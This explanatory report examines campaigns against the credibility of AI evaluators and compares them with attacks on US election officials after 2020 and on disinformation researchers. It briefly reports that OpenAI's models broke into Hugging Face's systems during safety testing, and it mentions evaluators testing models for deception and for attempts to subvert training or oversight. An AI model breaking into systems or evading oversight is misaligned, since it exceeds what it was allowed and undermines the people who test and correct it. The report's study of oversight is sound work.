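# Campaigns against the credibility of auditors as a threat to AI oversight

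## What AI auditors do, and why their findings depend on trust

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, and reports the result. An AI auditor is an outside body with a wider job. It checks a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using information the public does not have. Few of these bodies can compel a company to do anything, so their published findings change something only when executives, legislators or voters believe them.

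Critics can therefore discredit an evaluator's findings without disputing any test results, by persuading the audience that the evaluator is biased. Election officials, fact-checkers, scientific panels and weapons inspectors also depend on being believed, and opponents have campaigned against all of them. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, the Axios reporter Curi (2026) noted that some AI evaluators now face attacks for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and that has funded much AI safety work. Some of the charges against auditors, in AI and elsewhere, are true, which makes the subject awkward.

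### Who tests advanced AI, and what they can see

The first people to test a model are usually the developer's own staff. They have access to the model at every stage of training and can see how colleagues use it inside the company, but their employer has the most to lose from a bad result. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this conflict of interest could bias a company's judgement. The company that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also competing on speed and market position, and its safety team can come under pressure to narrow its questions or sign off early.

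Outside evaluators, such as university groups and non-profits like METR, which assesses the risks of the most advanced models, avoid most of that pressure but have far less access to the models. Brundage and colleagues, describing practice up to December 2025, found that most had only "black-box" access, meaning they could send a model prompts and read its answers, as any customer can, but could not inspect its internal workings. Fewer get a model before its public release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests on early versions of its models, and the outside teams choose their own methods. Even early access can be limited. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers said they got days to test a model where they used to get weeks, and researchers often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use.

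Those lost weeks matter because thorough testing takes weeks. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, among them the UK AI Security Institute and the US centre at the Commerce Department. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK institute published in 2024, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. Tests with manual work by specialists take another week or two. The deepest tier, in which domain experts attack the model at length and researchers may measure how much it helps people with a dangerous task, can take several weeks. A tester with only days can finish little beyond the automated tests, and the institute cautioned against making strong claims from those alone. It also thought the science too young to certify any system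 as safe. Its main advantage over private evaluators is that it can use national-security information in its tests.

The remaining auditors are commercial firms. The consultancy Accenture works as an evaluator for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and smaller companies such as EquiStamp specialise in building and running tests. Like financial auditors, these firms can come to depend on the clients they audit. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings of what happens when an auditor earns most of its revenue from a few large clients.

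Embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company, first appeared in autumn 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had argued for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Its main example was the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. Apollo argued that a check of the finished model just before release could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced places for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

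Auditors' access varies a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower plan to spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the internal messaging system where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such programmes, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors may ask to speak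 to employees outside the approved list.

All of this access depends on the companies' consent. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they still control access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, described the result to Axios: "you have to stay on their good side."

### Why outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests

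Readers who doubt an audit of an advanced AI model may be unable to have a second laboratory repeat it, unlike in most sciences, because the model may never be available outside the company that built it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the notes a model writes while working out an answer. The companies also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and then approved what METR could disclose.

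There are respectable reasons for secrecy. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive, so it prefers to show the evidence to an evaluator and have the evaluator publish reasoned conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, shows how this limits what readers can check. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it could help rival developers. METR kept the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and that METR found it informative, but they have to take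 the rest on trust. METR added that much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so a second evaluator with the same files might have reached different conclusions.

Even a public model is hard to retest. Companies update their systems often, so a finding may describe a version that is no longer available. The result also depends on the tester's skill and effort, because an ability may appear only after someone finds the right prompt, trains the model further or connects it to the right tools. Two competent teams can therefore get different answers without either having cheated. Testing can also be expensive. Chris Canal, the head of EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity test would require his company to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. If auditors published the test questions so that everyone could rerun them, developers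 could train on them and the scores would become meaningless.

### What a finding can change

Audits most immediately affect the release of a model. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American safety institutes that found safety problems, which the developers then addressed before release. Trust matters least for such findings because the developer can check them. If a tester shows that a certain prompt defeats a safeguard, the company's engineers can try it themselves. They can't check a judgement about overall risk this way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Such a judgement changes the company's conduct only if managers respect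 it, or if customers, investors and officials respect it enough to penalise the company for ignoring it.

Companies often give no public sign that they have acted on an auditor's finding. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors gathered 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports dated March 2023 to August 2026. They classed 179 of the findings as significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they could find no specific and proportionate public response, such as a new safeguard that the company openly credited to the finding. Companies may well have fixed some of these faults quietly, which a search of public documents would miss. But a quiet fix doesn't improve the evaluator's reputation, because nobody outside the company learns that the warning was right.

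Legislation is a slower route. NPR reported that after METR's November assessment, some people in the field called for new rules against using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. Legislators cannot rerun METR's analysis, and most could not judge it even if they saw the redacted pages. They have to decide whether METR is trustworthy enough for its findings to justify a law, so an opponent of the law only needs to make them doubt METR. Adverse findings have had a modest effect on policy so far. Casper and his co-authors found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 they could trace, and binding action in only one case.

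California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A legal duty would settle at least part of the question of access, but the findings would still depend on trust. The choice of auditor would become far more important, because somebody must decide who qualifies and whether a pass means anything. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. It cites a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, whose mandatory audits appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

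The general public has little besides the evaluator's name by which to judge a finding. When METR's November assessment came out, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and attributed the analysis to "an independent monitoring group". Few of AP's readers will have opened the assessment, so they had to rely on that description of METR as independent, which its critics dispute.

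### How suspicion changes the force of a finding

An example with invented numbers shows how much information a listener can lose by doubting an honest evaluator. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that the evaluator flags 90% of the dangerous models and mistakenly flags 10% of the safe ones. It then flags 180 dangerous models and 80 safe ones, so 180 of its 260 warnings are correct. A listener who fully trusts the evaluator should respond to a warning by raising the estimated chance of danger from 20% to about 69%. If the evaluator passes a model, the same listener should lower the estimate to about 3%, because only 20 of the 740 models it passes are dangerous.

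Now suppose critics have persuaded the listener that there is a 50% chance the evaluator is an alarmist who warns about everything. In half of the 1,000 cases, the evaluator is honest and issues 130 warnings, 90 of them correct. In the other half, it issues 500 warnings, of which 100 happen to be correct. Altogether, 190 of the 630 warnings are correct, so a trusting listener would be 69% confident that a given warning is correct, but this listener is only about 30% confident.

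The opposite charge is capture, which means that an overseer serves those it oversees. If a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator is captured and never warns, a warning remains just as credible, because only an honest evaluator would have issued it. An all-clear becomes less credible, because the 870 models that pass now include 110 dangerous ones, so passing lowers the chance of danger only to about 13%.

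| What the listener believes about the evaluator | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| It is honest | 69% | 3% |
| 50% likely that it always warns | 30% | 3% |
| 50% likely that it never warns | 69% | 13% |
| 25% likely that it always warns, 25% that it never does | 37% | 10% |

A charge of alarmism weakens an evaluator's warnings, while a charge of capture weakens its reassurances. The last row describes a listener who has heard both charges from opposing camps and half believes each. That listener gives less weight to everything the evaluator reports, even though the two camps disagree with each other.

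Even a 10% chance that the evaluator always warns lowers the listener's confidence in a warning from 69% to about 54%. Each warning also increases the suspicion of alarmism. The listener who began with a 50% suspicion should, after one warning, think it about 79% likely that the evaluator is an alarmist, because alarmists produce most of the warnings. An honest evaluator with only bad news to report will therefore look more and more like an alarmist. In this simple model, one honest all-clear would disprove the charge, and in practice it would still be some evidence against it.

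Real reports give reasons as well as a warning, and a reader who can weigh those reasons depends less on the author's character. Redaction removes some of that protection. The arithmetic also holds whether or not the evaluator deserves the suspicion. If it really is an alarmist half the time, 30% is the right answer and the critics have helped the listener. Suspicion does harm when it goes beyond what the facts support, so it is important to know whether a criticism is justified.

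### Telling scrutiny from manufactured distrust

Scrutiny is criticism that identifies a checkable fault in a finding, a method or an arrangement, and that a correction could resolve. Manufactured distrust comes from an organised effort that makes false charges, or that makes charges without caring whether they bear on the findings. Five questions help to distinguish the two, and they apply equally whether a company attacks an evaluator, an evaluator attacks a company, or a politician attacks either.

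- Is the charge true?
- Does it bear on the finding?
- Would a remedy satisfy the critic?
- Does the critic hold others to the same standard?
- Is the effort coordinated?

The evaluator METR (2026) provided a clear example of scrutiny in May 2026, when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR criticised a survey about the use of the company's model for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anyone with the survey could check those points, and Anthropic could answer them with a better survey or a more cautious conclusion. Von Arx's complaints about the embedded programme at OpenAI are of the same kind, because the company could address them by widening the list of approved employees and opening the messaging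 system.

Cases are harder to judge when the accusation is true. Suppose a critic points out that an evaluator's director used to work for the company being tested. That is a conflict of interest and a good reason to examine the finding more closely, but it does not show that the finding is wrong. It bears on the result if the director took part in the judgement. The evaluator could respond by recusing the director or by asking a second team to review the same evidence. A critic who then accepts the result, or points to a specific flaw in it, was scrutinizing the work, while one who drops the matter without comment and makes a new accusation was probably never interested in the answer. A critic who objects to the director's past job but not to the company's own safety tests, which its current employees produce, is applying the standard only when it is convenient.

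Coordination is the easiest of the five to misuse, because people with a sound complaint organise too. *Frontier AI Auditing* has more than forty authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain if outside assessment grows. Judged by coordination alone, the paper would look like an organised effort by interested parties to cast doubt on the companies' own testing, but what Brundage and colleagues write about access and contracts can be checked, and they propose remedies. Coordination matters mainly when counting voices, since twenty accounts repeating one unsupported accusation should count as one. It becomes manufactured distrust when the accusation is also false or irrelevant.

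The same questions also help keep an auditor under attack from treating all criticism as part of a campaign. That mistake is tempting because a real campaign usually mixes sound complaints with bad ones, and attacking its backers is easier than answering its arguments. But AI evaluation does have real weaknesses, since evaluators depend on the goodwill of the companies they test and their methods are young. An auditor who answers a question about sample size by asking who pays the questioner is using the same method as the people it complains about. Any fault in the finding then goes uncorrected, and listeners who could see that the question was fair have good reason to trust the auditor less. Apollo Research dealt with part of this problem in advance. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo treated as an essential part of the pilot,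 so critics can ask Apollo what it could not examine.

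## United States election officials after 2020

American election officials certify results that nearly half the voters did not want, so they need the losing side to believe them. Joe Biden won the November 2020 presidential election, and the defeated president, Donald Trump, claimed that fraud had deprived him of victory. The campaign that followed is unusually well documented, because courts, state officials and private reviewers tested its claims, and pollsters tracked who believed them.

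### From a disputed result to named people

In December 2020 Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani began to talk about a video of two election workers, Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss, at a vote-counting centre in Fulton County, Georgia. According to Mother Jones' *Rudy Giuliani Ordered to Pay $148 Million to the Election Workers*, he used a misleadingly cropped version to claim that the women had pulled "suitcases" of illegal ballots from under a table. He also accused them of passing USB devices to each other as if they were drugs. Moss later told a congressional committee that the object was a ginger mint. The women received many threats, and Courthouse News' *Giuliani on hook for $148 million to Georgia election workers* reported that they testified they had feared for their lives.

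Other Trump allies accused Dominion Voting Systems, which made the voting machines used in Georgia and many other states, of switching votes to Biden. Fox News broadcast the accusation nationally.

People who complain about a county's procedures have to identify which procedure failed. An accusation against two women in a video is much easier to follow and repeat, and it gives angry people someone to call. The accusation was also specific enough to check, which is normally a sign of real scrutiny, but the accusers kept repeating it after the checks contradicted it.

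### The courts and the Arizona review

Trump and his supporters brought 64 cases over the results in six states, according to *Lost, Not Stolen* (2022), a review by eight prominent conservatives, including former Republican senators and retired federal judges. Courts dismissed 20 of the cases before any hearing on the merits, and the plaintiffs dropped another 14. The other 30 did reach a hearing on the merits, so the claim that no judge ever looked at the substance is false. The plaintiffs won one case, in Pennsylvania, which involved too few votes to change the result.

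In 2021, Arizona's Republican-led Senate commissioned its own review of the 2020 election in Maricopa County, the state's most populous. It hired Cyber Ninjas, a Florida firm with no experience of auditing elections, whose chief executive had promoted claims of fraud. Groups that supported Trump paid most of the bill. The firm's hand count of about 2.1 million ballots gave Biden 99 more votes than the official result and Trump 261 fewer.

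Cyber Ninjas had a conflict of interest by ordinary standards, but the result it reported went against that interest. This makes its count more persuasive, just as an all-clear is more persuasive when it comes from a supposed alarmist. But the count did not settle the argument. The firm's report also listed suspicions about voter records and ballot handling, which Trump presented as proof of fraud.

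### How a risk-limiting audit works

A lawsuit or a specially hired firm is a poor routine check because each side can reject the judge or the firm. A risk-limiting audit, which checks a sample of paper ballots by hand, is designed to need less trust in whoever runs it. Lindeman and Stark (2012) define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported winner actually lost. A 10% limit means that a wrong result has at least a 90% chance of being corrected, not that the announced result has a 10% chance of being wrong.

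The simplest version goes as follows.

1. Officials write a list of where they keep the ballots, such as "batch 1 has 227 ballots", so that every ballot has its own number.
2. People in the room produce a random starting number, for instance by rolling dice. A published computer formula turns it into a list of ballots to pull.
3. Auditors fetch those ballots and read them by eye.
4. They keep a running score that starts at 1. It rises with each vote for the reported winner and falls with each vote for anyone else.
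5. If the score climbs high enough, the audit stops and the result stands. If it falls very low, officials count every ballot by hand.

Lindeman and Stark give the arithmetic for a candidate who reportedly won 60% of the vote. The auditors first subtract one percentage point to make a needless full count less likely. Starting with a score of 1, they multiply it by 1.18 (twice 0.59) for each vote for the winner and by 0.82 (twice 0.41) for each vote for someone else. They stop when the score passes 9.9 and order a full count if it falls below 0.011. Fourteen votes in a row for the winner would be enough to stop, since 1.18 to the 14th power is 10.15.

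The figure of 9.9 comes from the 10% risk limit. If the reported winner had actually tied, half the ballots would multiply the score by 1.18 and half by 0.82, which averages out at exactly 1. The score would then behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, and a gambler who starts with $1 has only about one chance in ten of ever reaching $9.90. The chance is even lower if the reported winner actually lost.

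The number of ballots an audit has to check depends mainly on how close the race was and hardly at all on how many people voted. An audit checks about 120 ballots on average if the winner's true share is 60%, 480 if it is 55% and 3,860 if it is 52%. In California in 2008, where 13.7 million people voted and Barack Obama won 61.1%, checking roughly 97 ballots could have confirmed the result.

A second type of audit compares individual ballots with the way a computer read them. Merced County, California, used one in November 2011 to check a mayoral race decided by 194 votes. The team posted the computer's reading of all 7,120 ballots online before the audit began, so that nobody could alter it. Each of the four people present then supplied two digits of the random starting number. The formula picked 198 ballots, all of them matched the computer's reading, and the audit ended.

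A losing candidate's representative can take part in each of these steps without having to trust the county clerk. By supplying some of the digits, the representative can prevent anyone from rigging the sample, even if everyone else in the room is colluding. The formula is public, so anyone can rerun it and confirm that the auditors pulled the right ballots. The representative can then look at each ballot and do the multiplication on a pocket calculator.

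The audit requires a complete and unaltered set of paper ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that it "might be mere theater" if officials cannot show that nobody added, removed or altered any.

### Georgia's hand count

Georgia's first count in 2020 put Biden ahead by 0.3%. Auditing a sample at that margin would have required so many ballots that officials counted every ballot by hand instead. *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020), by VotingWorks, the non-profit that supplied the audit software, describes how teams in all 159 counties sorted and counted just over 5 million ballots in nine days. They found 2,475,141 votes for Biden and 2,462,857 for Trump, a lead of 12,284. The vote total differed from the machine count by about 0.1%, well below the 1% to 1.5% that earlier research suggested human error alone would cause. The Georgia Secretary of State announced in *Historic First Statewide Audit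 of Paper Ballots Upholds Result of Presidential Race* (2020) that the audit had confirmed the winner.

One of the most damaging criticisms of that audit came from Philip Stark, the Berkeley statistician who helped develop the method and co-wrote the 2012 guide. In *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity* (Stark, 2024), he examines the published records and reports that Fulton County's teams filled in 1,927 tally sheets, but that the official spreadsheet has only 1,916 rows for the county. He identified eleven missing sheets, which recorded more than 3,900 votes. He also found that the first machine count included some ballots at least twice and the machine recount included some at least three times.

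Adding the missing sheets would widen Biden's lead by 706 votes, since they hold 2,288 votes for him and 1,582 for Trump. Stark's more basic objection is that counting paper ballots repeats any error the machines made in printing them. Georgia makes in-person voters use a touchscreen that prints their ballot, and few voters check the printout. Stark concludes that there is no evidence that the reported outcome was wrong, and none that it was right. The second claim seems too strong, because three counts that agree on the winner are some evidence, and nobody has shown that the machines misprinted votes. But the state did claim more than its audit could support, notably when Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger asserted that it proved "no votes were flipped".

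Stark's complaint counts as scrutiny under the tests set out earlier, because he names the missing sheets, anyone can look them up, and better record-keeping and hand-marked ballots would answer most of it. Yet according to Stark, Raffensperger publicly portrayed the security experts on the other side of a lawsuit over the state's touchscreens as "stop-the-steal" conspiracy theorists. In doing so, he used a false accusation he had himself stood up to as a way to dismiss valid criticism. Stark could find the missing sheets only because Georgia had published images of them, so a state that published less would have looked more reliable.

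Georgia's next presidential audit used a sample of ballots. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024) reports a 5% risk limit and a hand count of 442 batches, of which 381 matched the machine totals exactly. The differences in the rest were within the error expected of a hand count.

### Threats, resignations and the 2026 midterms

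The Brennan Center, a policy institute, surveys local election officials every year. For its *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), 834 officials responded in January and February, and 32% said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job. That figure covers a wide range of conduct, since the survey counted demeaning comments as abuse. A smaller group, 14%, had received threats, and 65% of that group had received them in person, or about one in eleven respondents.

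The overall figure was 38% in 2025. The margin of error was three points in each year, so the fall is probably real. Both figures call for caution, because fewer than one in ten of the officials invited in 2026 replied, and those with a bad experience may have been more likely to reply, which could make the figures too high. But a survey of serving officials also misses anyone whom threats have already driven out, which could make them too low.

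An earlier Brennan Center survey report described high turnover among election officials and explained how it can cause further turnover. Experienced people resign, their replacements make more administrative mistakes, and the mistakes fuel new conspiracy theories and threats. Moss testified in 2022 that none of the permanent staff in the Fulton County video still worked there. In the 2026 survey, more than half of officials worried that intimidation would make it harder to keep or recruit workers.

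By then officials also feared the federal government. In the survey, 45% were concerned about politically motivated investigations of election officials. On the eve of the November 3, 2026 midterms, *The Trump administration's threats to prosecute election officials have stoked fear* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reported that federal agents had turned up at election offices and pressed officials to set ballots aside. More than a dozen local and state officials told reporters that they were hiring outside lawyers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials prepare for chaos as Donald Trump aims to swing midterms*. *Election 2026* (2026), from the newsletter America 2.0, noted in late October that the Justice Department was asking courts to hold back results in Alaska and Los Angeles County. Someone also sent more than 100 suspicious letters to election officials across the country, according to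 Votebeat's *More than 100 suspicious letters sent to election officials* (2026), and some contained an unknown substance.

The Democrats won control of Congress. Parks (2026) reported in *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* that the president did not at first dispute the outcome, but that fewer than half of Republicans considered the elections "free and fair".

### What the defamation suits repaired

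Freeman and Moss sued Giuliani in December 2021, a year after he first accused them. The court ruled against him by default in August 2023, and a jury set the damages at $148.1 million that December, according to Willkie (2025), the law firm that represented the two women without charge. Because of the default, no jury weighed the accusation itself. Giuliani had repeatedly ignored requests for evidence, as Talking Points Memo's *Jury Holds Rudy Liable For $148 Million For Defaming Election Workers* explains, and during the trial over damages he repeated his claims outside the courtroom.

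Giuliani and the two election workers settled in January 2025. Neumeister and Sisak (2025) report that he kept his homes and belongings, paid an undisclosed sum and promised never again to speak ill of the women. Murphy (2025), in *Rudy Giuliani satisfies Fulton County election workers' $148 million defamation case*, wrote that he had paid the full amount, but this is hard to reconcile with the settlement's confidentiality and his shortage of cash.

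Dominion got a better result, and got it sooner. Fox News agreed to pay it $787.5 million in April 2023, on the morning the trial was due to start, according to Mediaite's *Rudy Giuliani Ordered to Pay $148 Million to Georgia Election Workers*. The judge had already ruled that the statements about Dominion were false. Fox acknowledged that ruling but did not have to apologise on air.

The suits brought money and formal vindication to the people and the company named, but did much less for the reputation of the election. The Fox settlement came almost two and a half years after the vote, and Giuliani's promise of silence came after the next presidential election. YouGov (2026) found in February that 68% of Republicans still thought Trump had received more votes than Biden in 2020, while 19% thought Biden had. The share might have been higher without the lawsuits, and broadcasters may now be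 more careful, but neither effect is visible in the polls. Government bodies in the United States also cannot sue for defamation, so Fulton County had no such remedy for attacks on the county itself.

### Whether confidence follows procedure or the winner

If voters judged an election by its procedures, supporters of both parties should gain or lose confidence together, because they vote under the same rules. The Pew Research Center has asked voters much the same questions after each recent election. The table draws on Pew Research Center (2020), Pew's *Voters Broadly Positive About How Elections Were Conducted* (2024) and, for the midterms, a news summary of Pew's results, *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026). The columns on mail ballots show the share of respondents at least somewhat confident that officials had counted those ballots as voters intended.

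| Election and winner | Run well: winning side | Run well: losing side | Mail count: winning side | Mail count: losing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Biden | 94% | 21% | 95% | 19% |
| 2024, Trump | 93% | 84% | 72% | 78% |
| 2026, Democrats | 97% | 63% | 94% | 44% |

Republican and Democratic voters' views of how well elections are run have twice moved in opposite directions. Between 2020 and 2024, the share who thought the election was well run rose by 72 points among Trump's voters and fell by 10 among the Democratic candidate's voters. In 2026, the share fell by 30 points among Republican voters and rose by 13 among Democratic voters. Procedures changed a little, since fewer people voted by mail in 2024 than during the pandemic. This change could explain some of the Republicans' recovery, but not why their confidence in the mail count then fell from 72% to 44%.

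Different people vote in different years, so part of these shifts could come from a changing electorate. The States United Democracy Center's *Survey* avoids this problem by questioning the same 1,222 Americans just before and just after the 2026 midterms. The share of Democrats who were confident in American elections rose from 56% to 73%, while the share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%. The organisation calls this the "winner effect".

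Winning may not fully explain why Democrats' confidence recovered. Daniller (2026), in *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections’ fairness and accuracy?*, found that it had fallen before the vote, from 77% in the summer of 2024 to 58% in July. In Swenson and Sanders (2026), *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but still exceeds Republicans'*, one Democratic voter feared that Republicans would intimidate voters or seize ballots. Such fears had some basis, since federal agents were visiting election offices. Some of the recovery may be relief that the worst had not happened.

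Voters can also keep their confidence in an election when their side loses. In 2024 Kamala Harris conceded, and 84% of her voters thought the election was well run. In 2020 Pew found that only 21% of Trump's voters thought so, at a time when he was still contesting his defeat. The 2026 figure, which followed a campaign full of accusations and a result that Trump at first accepted, lies between the two. Three elections cannot prove that the winner determines which side has doubts and that the losing side's leaders strongly influence how deep those doubts are, but they are consistent with that view. Election officials can do little about either. To limit the damage, researchers have tried prebunking, which means warning voters about a false claim before they encounter it.

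Voters' direct experience of elections seems to give officials' credibility some protection. After the 2026 midterms, 94% of voters said their own community had run the election well, while 83% said the same of the country as a whole. Even among Republican voters, 81% were confident that officials had counted their own ballot accurately.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

AI evaluators are more exposed than election officials in at least one respect. Republicans regained confidence in elections when they won in 2024, and Democrats did when they won in 2026. An AI evaluator that mostly reports dangers will disappoint the same companies and politicians each time, so it cannot count on a later result to regain their confidence. Almost nobody can watch an evaluator at work and form their own opinion, as voters can at a local polling station.

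Critics could easily blame individual AI evaluators too, because evaluation teams are small and often sign their reports, and a junior tester is easier to attack than an institution. Freeman and Moss depended on lawyers who worked for free and whose help came a year after the threats began. An evaluator that arranges legal help and security in advance would spare its staff that wait. Resignations would also do damage, because few people can do this work, and any errors by hastily hired replacements would give critics stronger evidence than they had before.

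AI auditors lack election officials' main protection, the paper ballot, which the voter can check and which exists apart from the software that counts it. The number of ballots is fixed, rules govern how each one is read, and counting them gives a definite answer to who got more votes. An AI evaluation has no fixed set of records to sample. Its raw evidence is the output of the system under test, often produced on computers that the developer controls, and counting cannot settle whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The nearest equivalent to a paper ballot is a narrow finding that others can repeat, such as a prompt that defeats a safeguard.

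## Fact-checkers and disinformation researchers

Fact-checkers judge whether public claims are true, and disinformation researchers study how false claims spread. Their work changes what people see on Facebook or X (formerly Twitter) only if the platform acts on it, so, like AI evaluators, they need powerful companies to believe them. Starting in 2022, critics on the American right accused both groups of belonging to a "censorship industry" that worked with the government to silence conservatives. Parts of the accusation were true, but the statistic that made it famous was badly wrong.

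### How the Election Integrity Partnership worked

The critics' main target was the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers who tracked rumours about voting in the 2020 election. The idea came from four students who had interned at the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with funding from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied abuse of the internet. According to the Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021), local election officials had nowhere to send false claims about their procedures, and no federal agency had the job of correcting claims that Americans made. The Observatory consulted CISA and set up the Partnership with the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the analytics firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

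The Election Integrity Partnership's response to the "Sharpiegate" rumour was typical of its work. People claimed that poll workers in Arizona were giving Trump supporters felt-tip pens so that machines could not read their ballots. The Partnership opened a "ticket", an internal file with links to posts that made the claim. Junior analysts looked for an existing fact-check, senior ones traced where a claim had started and how far it had spread, and a manager decided whether to share the ticket with platforms or election officials. The platforms then decided for themselves how to respond. In an October 2022 statement, the Partnership noted that many Sharpiegate posts had stayed online, though some may have carried labels.

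The Partnership's own analysts opened 79% of the tickets. Another 16% came from the Center for Internet Security, which mostly passed on reports from election officials. The Democratic National Committee and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, an office that countered foreign propaganda, also filed some. The Partnership had also invited the Republican National Committee, which did not reply.

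### From a small website to a House hearing

Mike Benz, a speechwriter in the first Trump administration who spent its last months at the State Department, launched the Foundation for Freedom Online in April 2022. Type Investigations' *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (2026) found that the foundation had only a few contributors and was not registered as a non-profit. It also traced Benz's interest in censorship to Frame Game, an anonymous channel that mixed the subject with antisemitic and white-identity content. Benz says he contributed to the channel only "in a very limited manner". His past cannot show whether his claims about the Partnership are true.

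In April 2022, the Biden administration announced a Disinformation Governance Board. The name sounded ominous, and the administration gave few details about what the board would do. Its head, Nina Jankowicz, resigned three weeks later, citing personal attacks and threats, and the board never met. By the midterms that November, the Foundation for Freedom Online (2022) was writing about a "DHS censorship network", referring to the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

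The idea reached Congress within months. On March 2, 2023, Benz joined an online audio discussion with Matt Taibbi, one of the journalists who had received internal Twitter documents from the company's new owner, Elon Musk. *Matt Taibbi and Mike Benz* (DiResta, 2026) includes a transcript. Renée DiResta was the Observatory's research manager, so she has a stake in the story. A week after the discussion, Taibbi and another journalist, Michael Shellenberger, testified about a "censorship-industrial complex" at a hearing that Republican congressman Jim Jordan had called. Shellenberger credited Benz with revealing the government's role to him.

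Type Investigations counted nearly 30,000 posts on X using the phrase or its variants between 2011 and March 2026, and they clearly peaked in the month of that hearing. Of the 13,475 accounts involved, 71% posted or reposted such material only once, while Benz did so more than 440 times. The counts are incomplete because X limits what its search returns, but they suggest that a few people did most of the promoting.

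### What the 22 million tweets were

In February 2023, *Mike Benz (Part 1)* (Jekielek, 2023) quoted Benz as saying that the Partnership had categorised 22 million tweets as misinformation "for purposes of takedowns or throttling". Testimony to the Kansas Legislature (2023) repeated the Foundation's version, in which 22 million tweets had been "labeled" misinformation. The figure then appeared in the announcement of a lawsuit against the researchers.

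The number comes from the fifth chapter of *The Long Fuse*. Between August and December 2020, the researchers collected 859 million tweets containing election terms such as "ballots" or "fraud". After their live monitoring ended on November 30, they grouped 181 of the more important tickets into 153 "incidents", each covering the spread of one story. They searched the collection for tweets connected with these incidents and found 21,897,364.

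These tweets came from three searches. About 5.9 million were tweets named in the tickets and their retweets, quotations and replies. Another 1.1 million contained a link recorded in a ticket. The remaining 14.9 million (68%) only matched keywords for a story. A third of the total concerned one story, the claim that Dominion's machines had switched votes.

The 22 million figure therefore measures how much people talked about these stories on Twitter, including to argue against them. One false claim, about ballots pre-filled in China, circulated more among left-leaning accounts than right-leaning ones, entirely because left-leaning accounts were debunking it.

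According to the second chapter, 363 of the Partnership's 639 tickets went to at least one outside organisation, and 220 of them went to Twitter. On December 7, 2020, the researchers ran a program that visited 4,832 links from the tickets, across five platforms, and recorded what a visitor would see.

| Count in *The Long Fuse* | Number |
|---|---|
| Election tweets collected | 859 million |
| Tweets connected with the 153 incidents | 21.9 million |
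| Links from tickets that the researchers checked | 4,832 |
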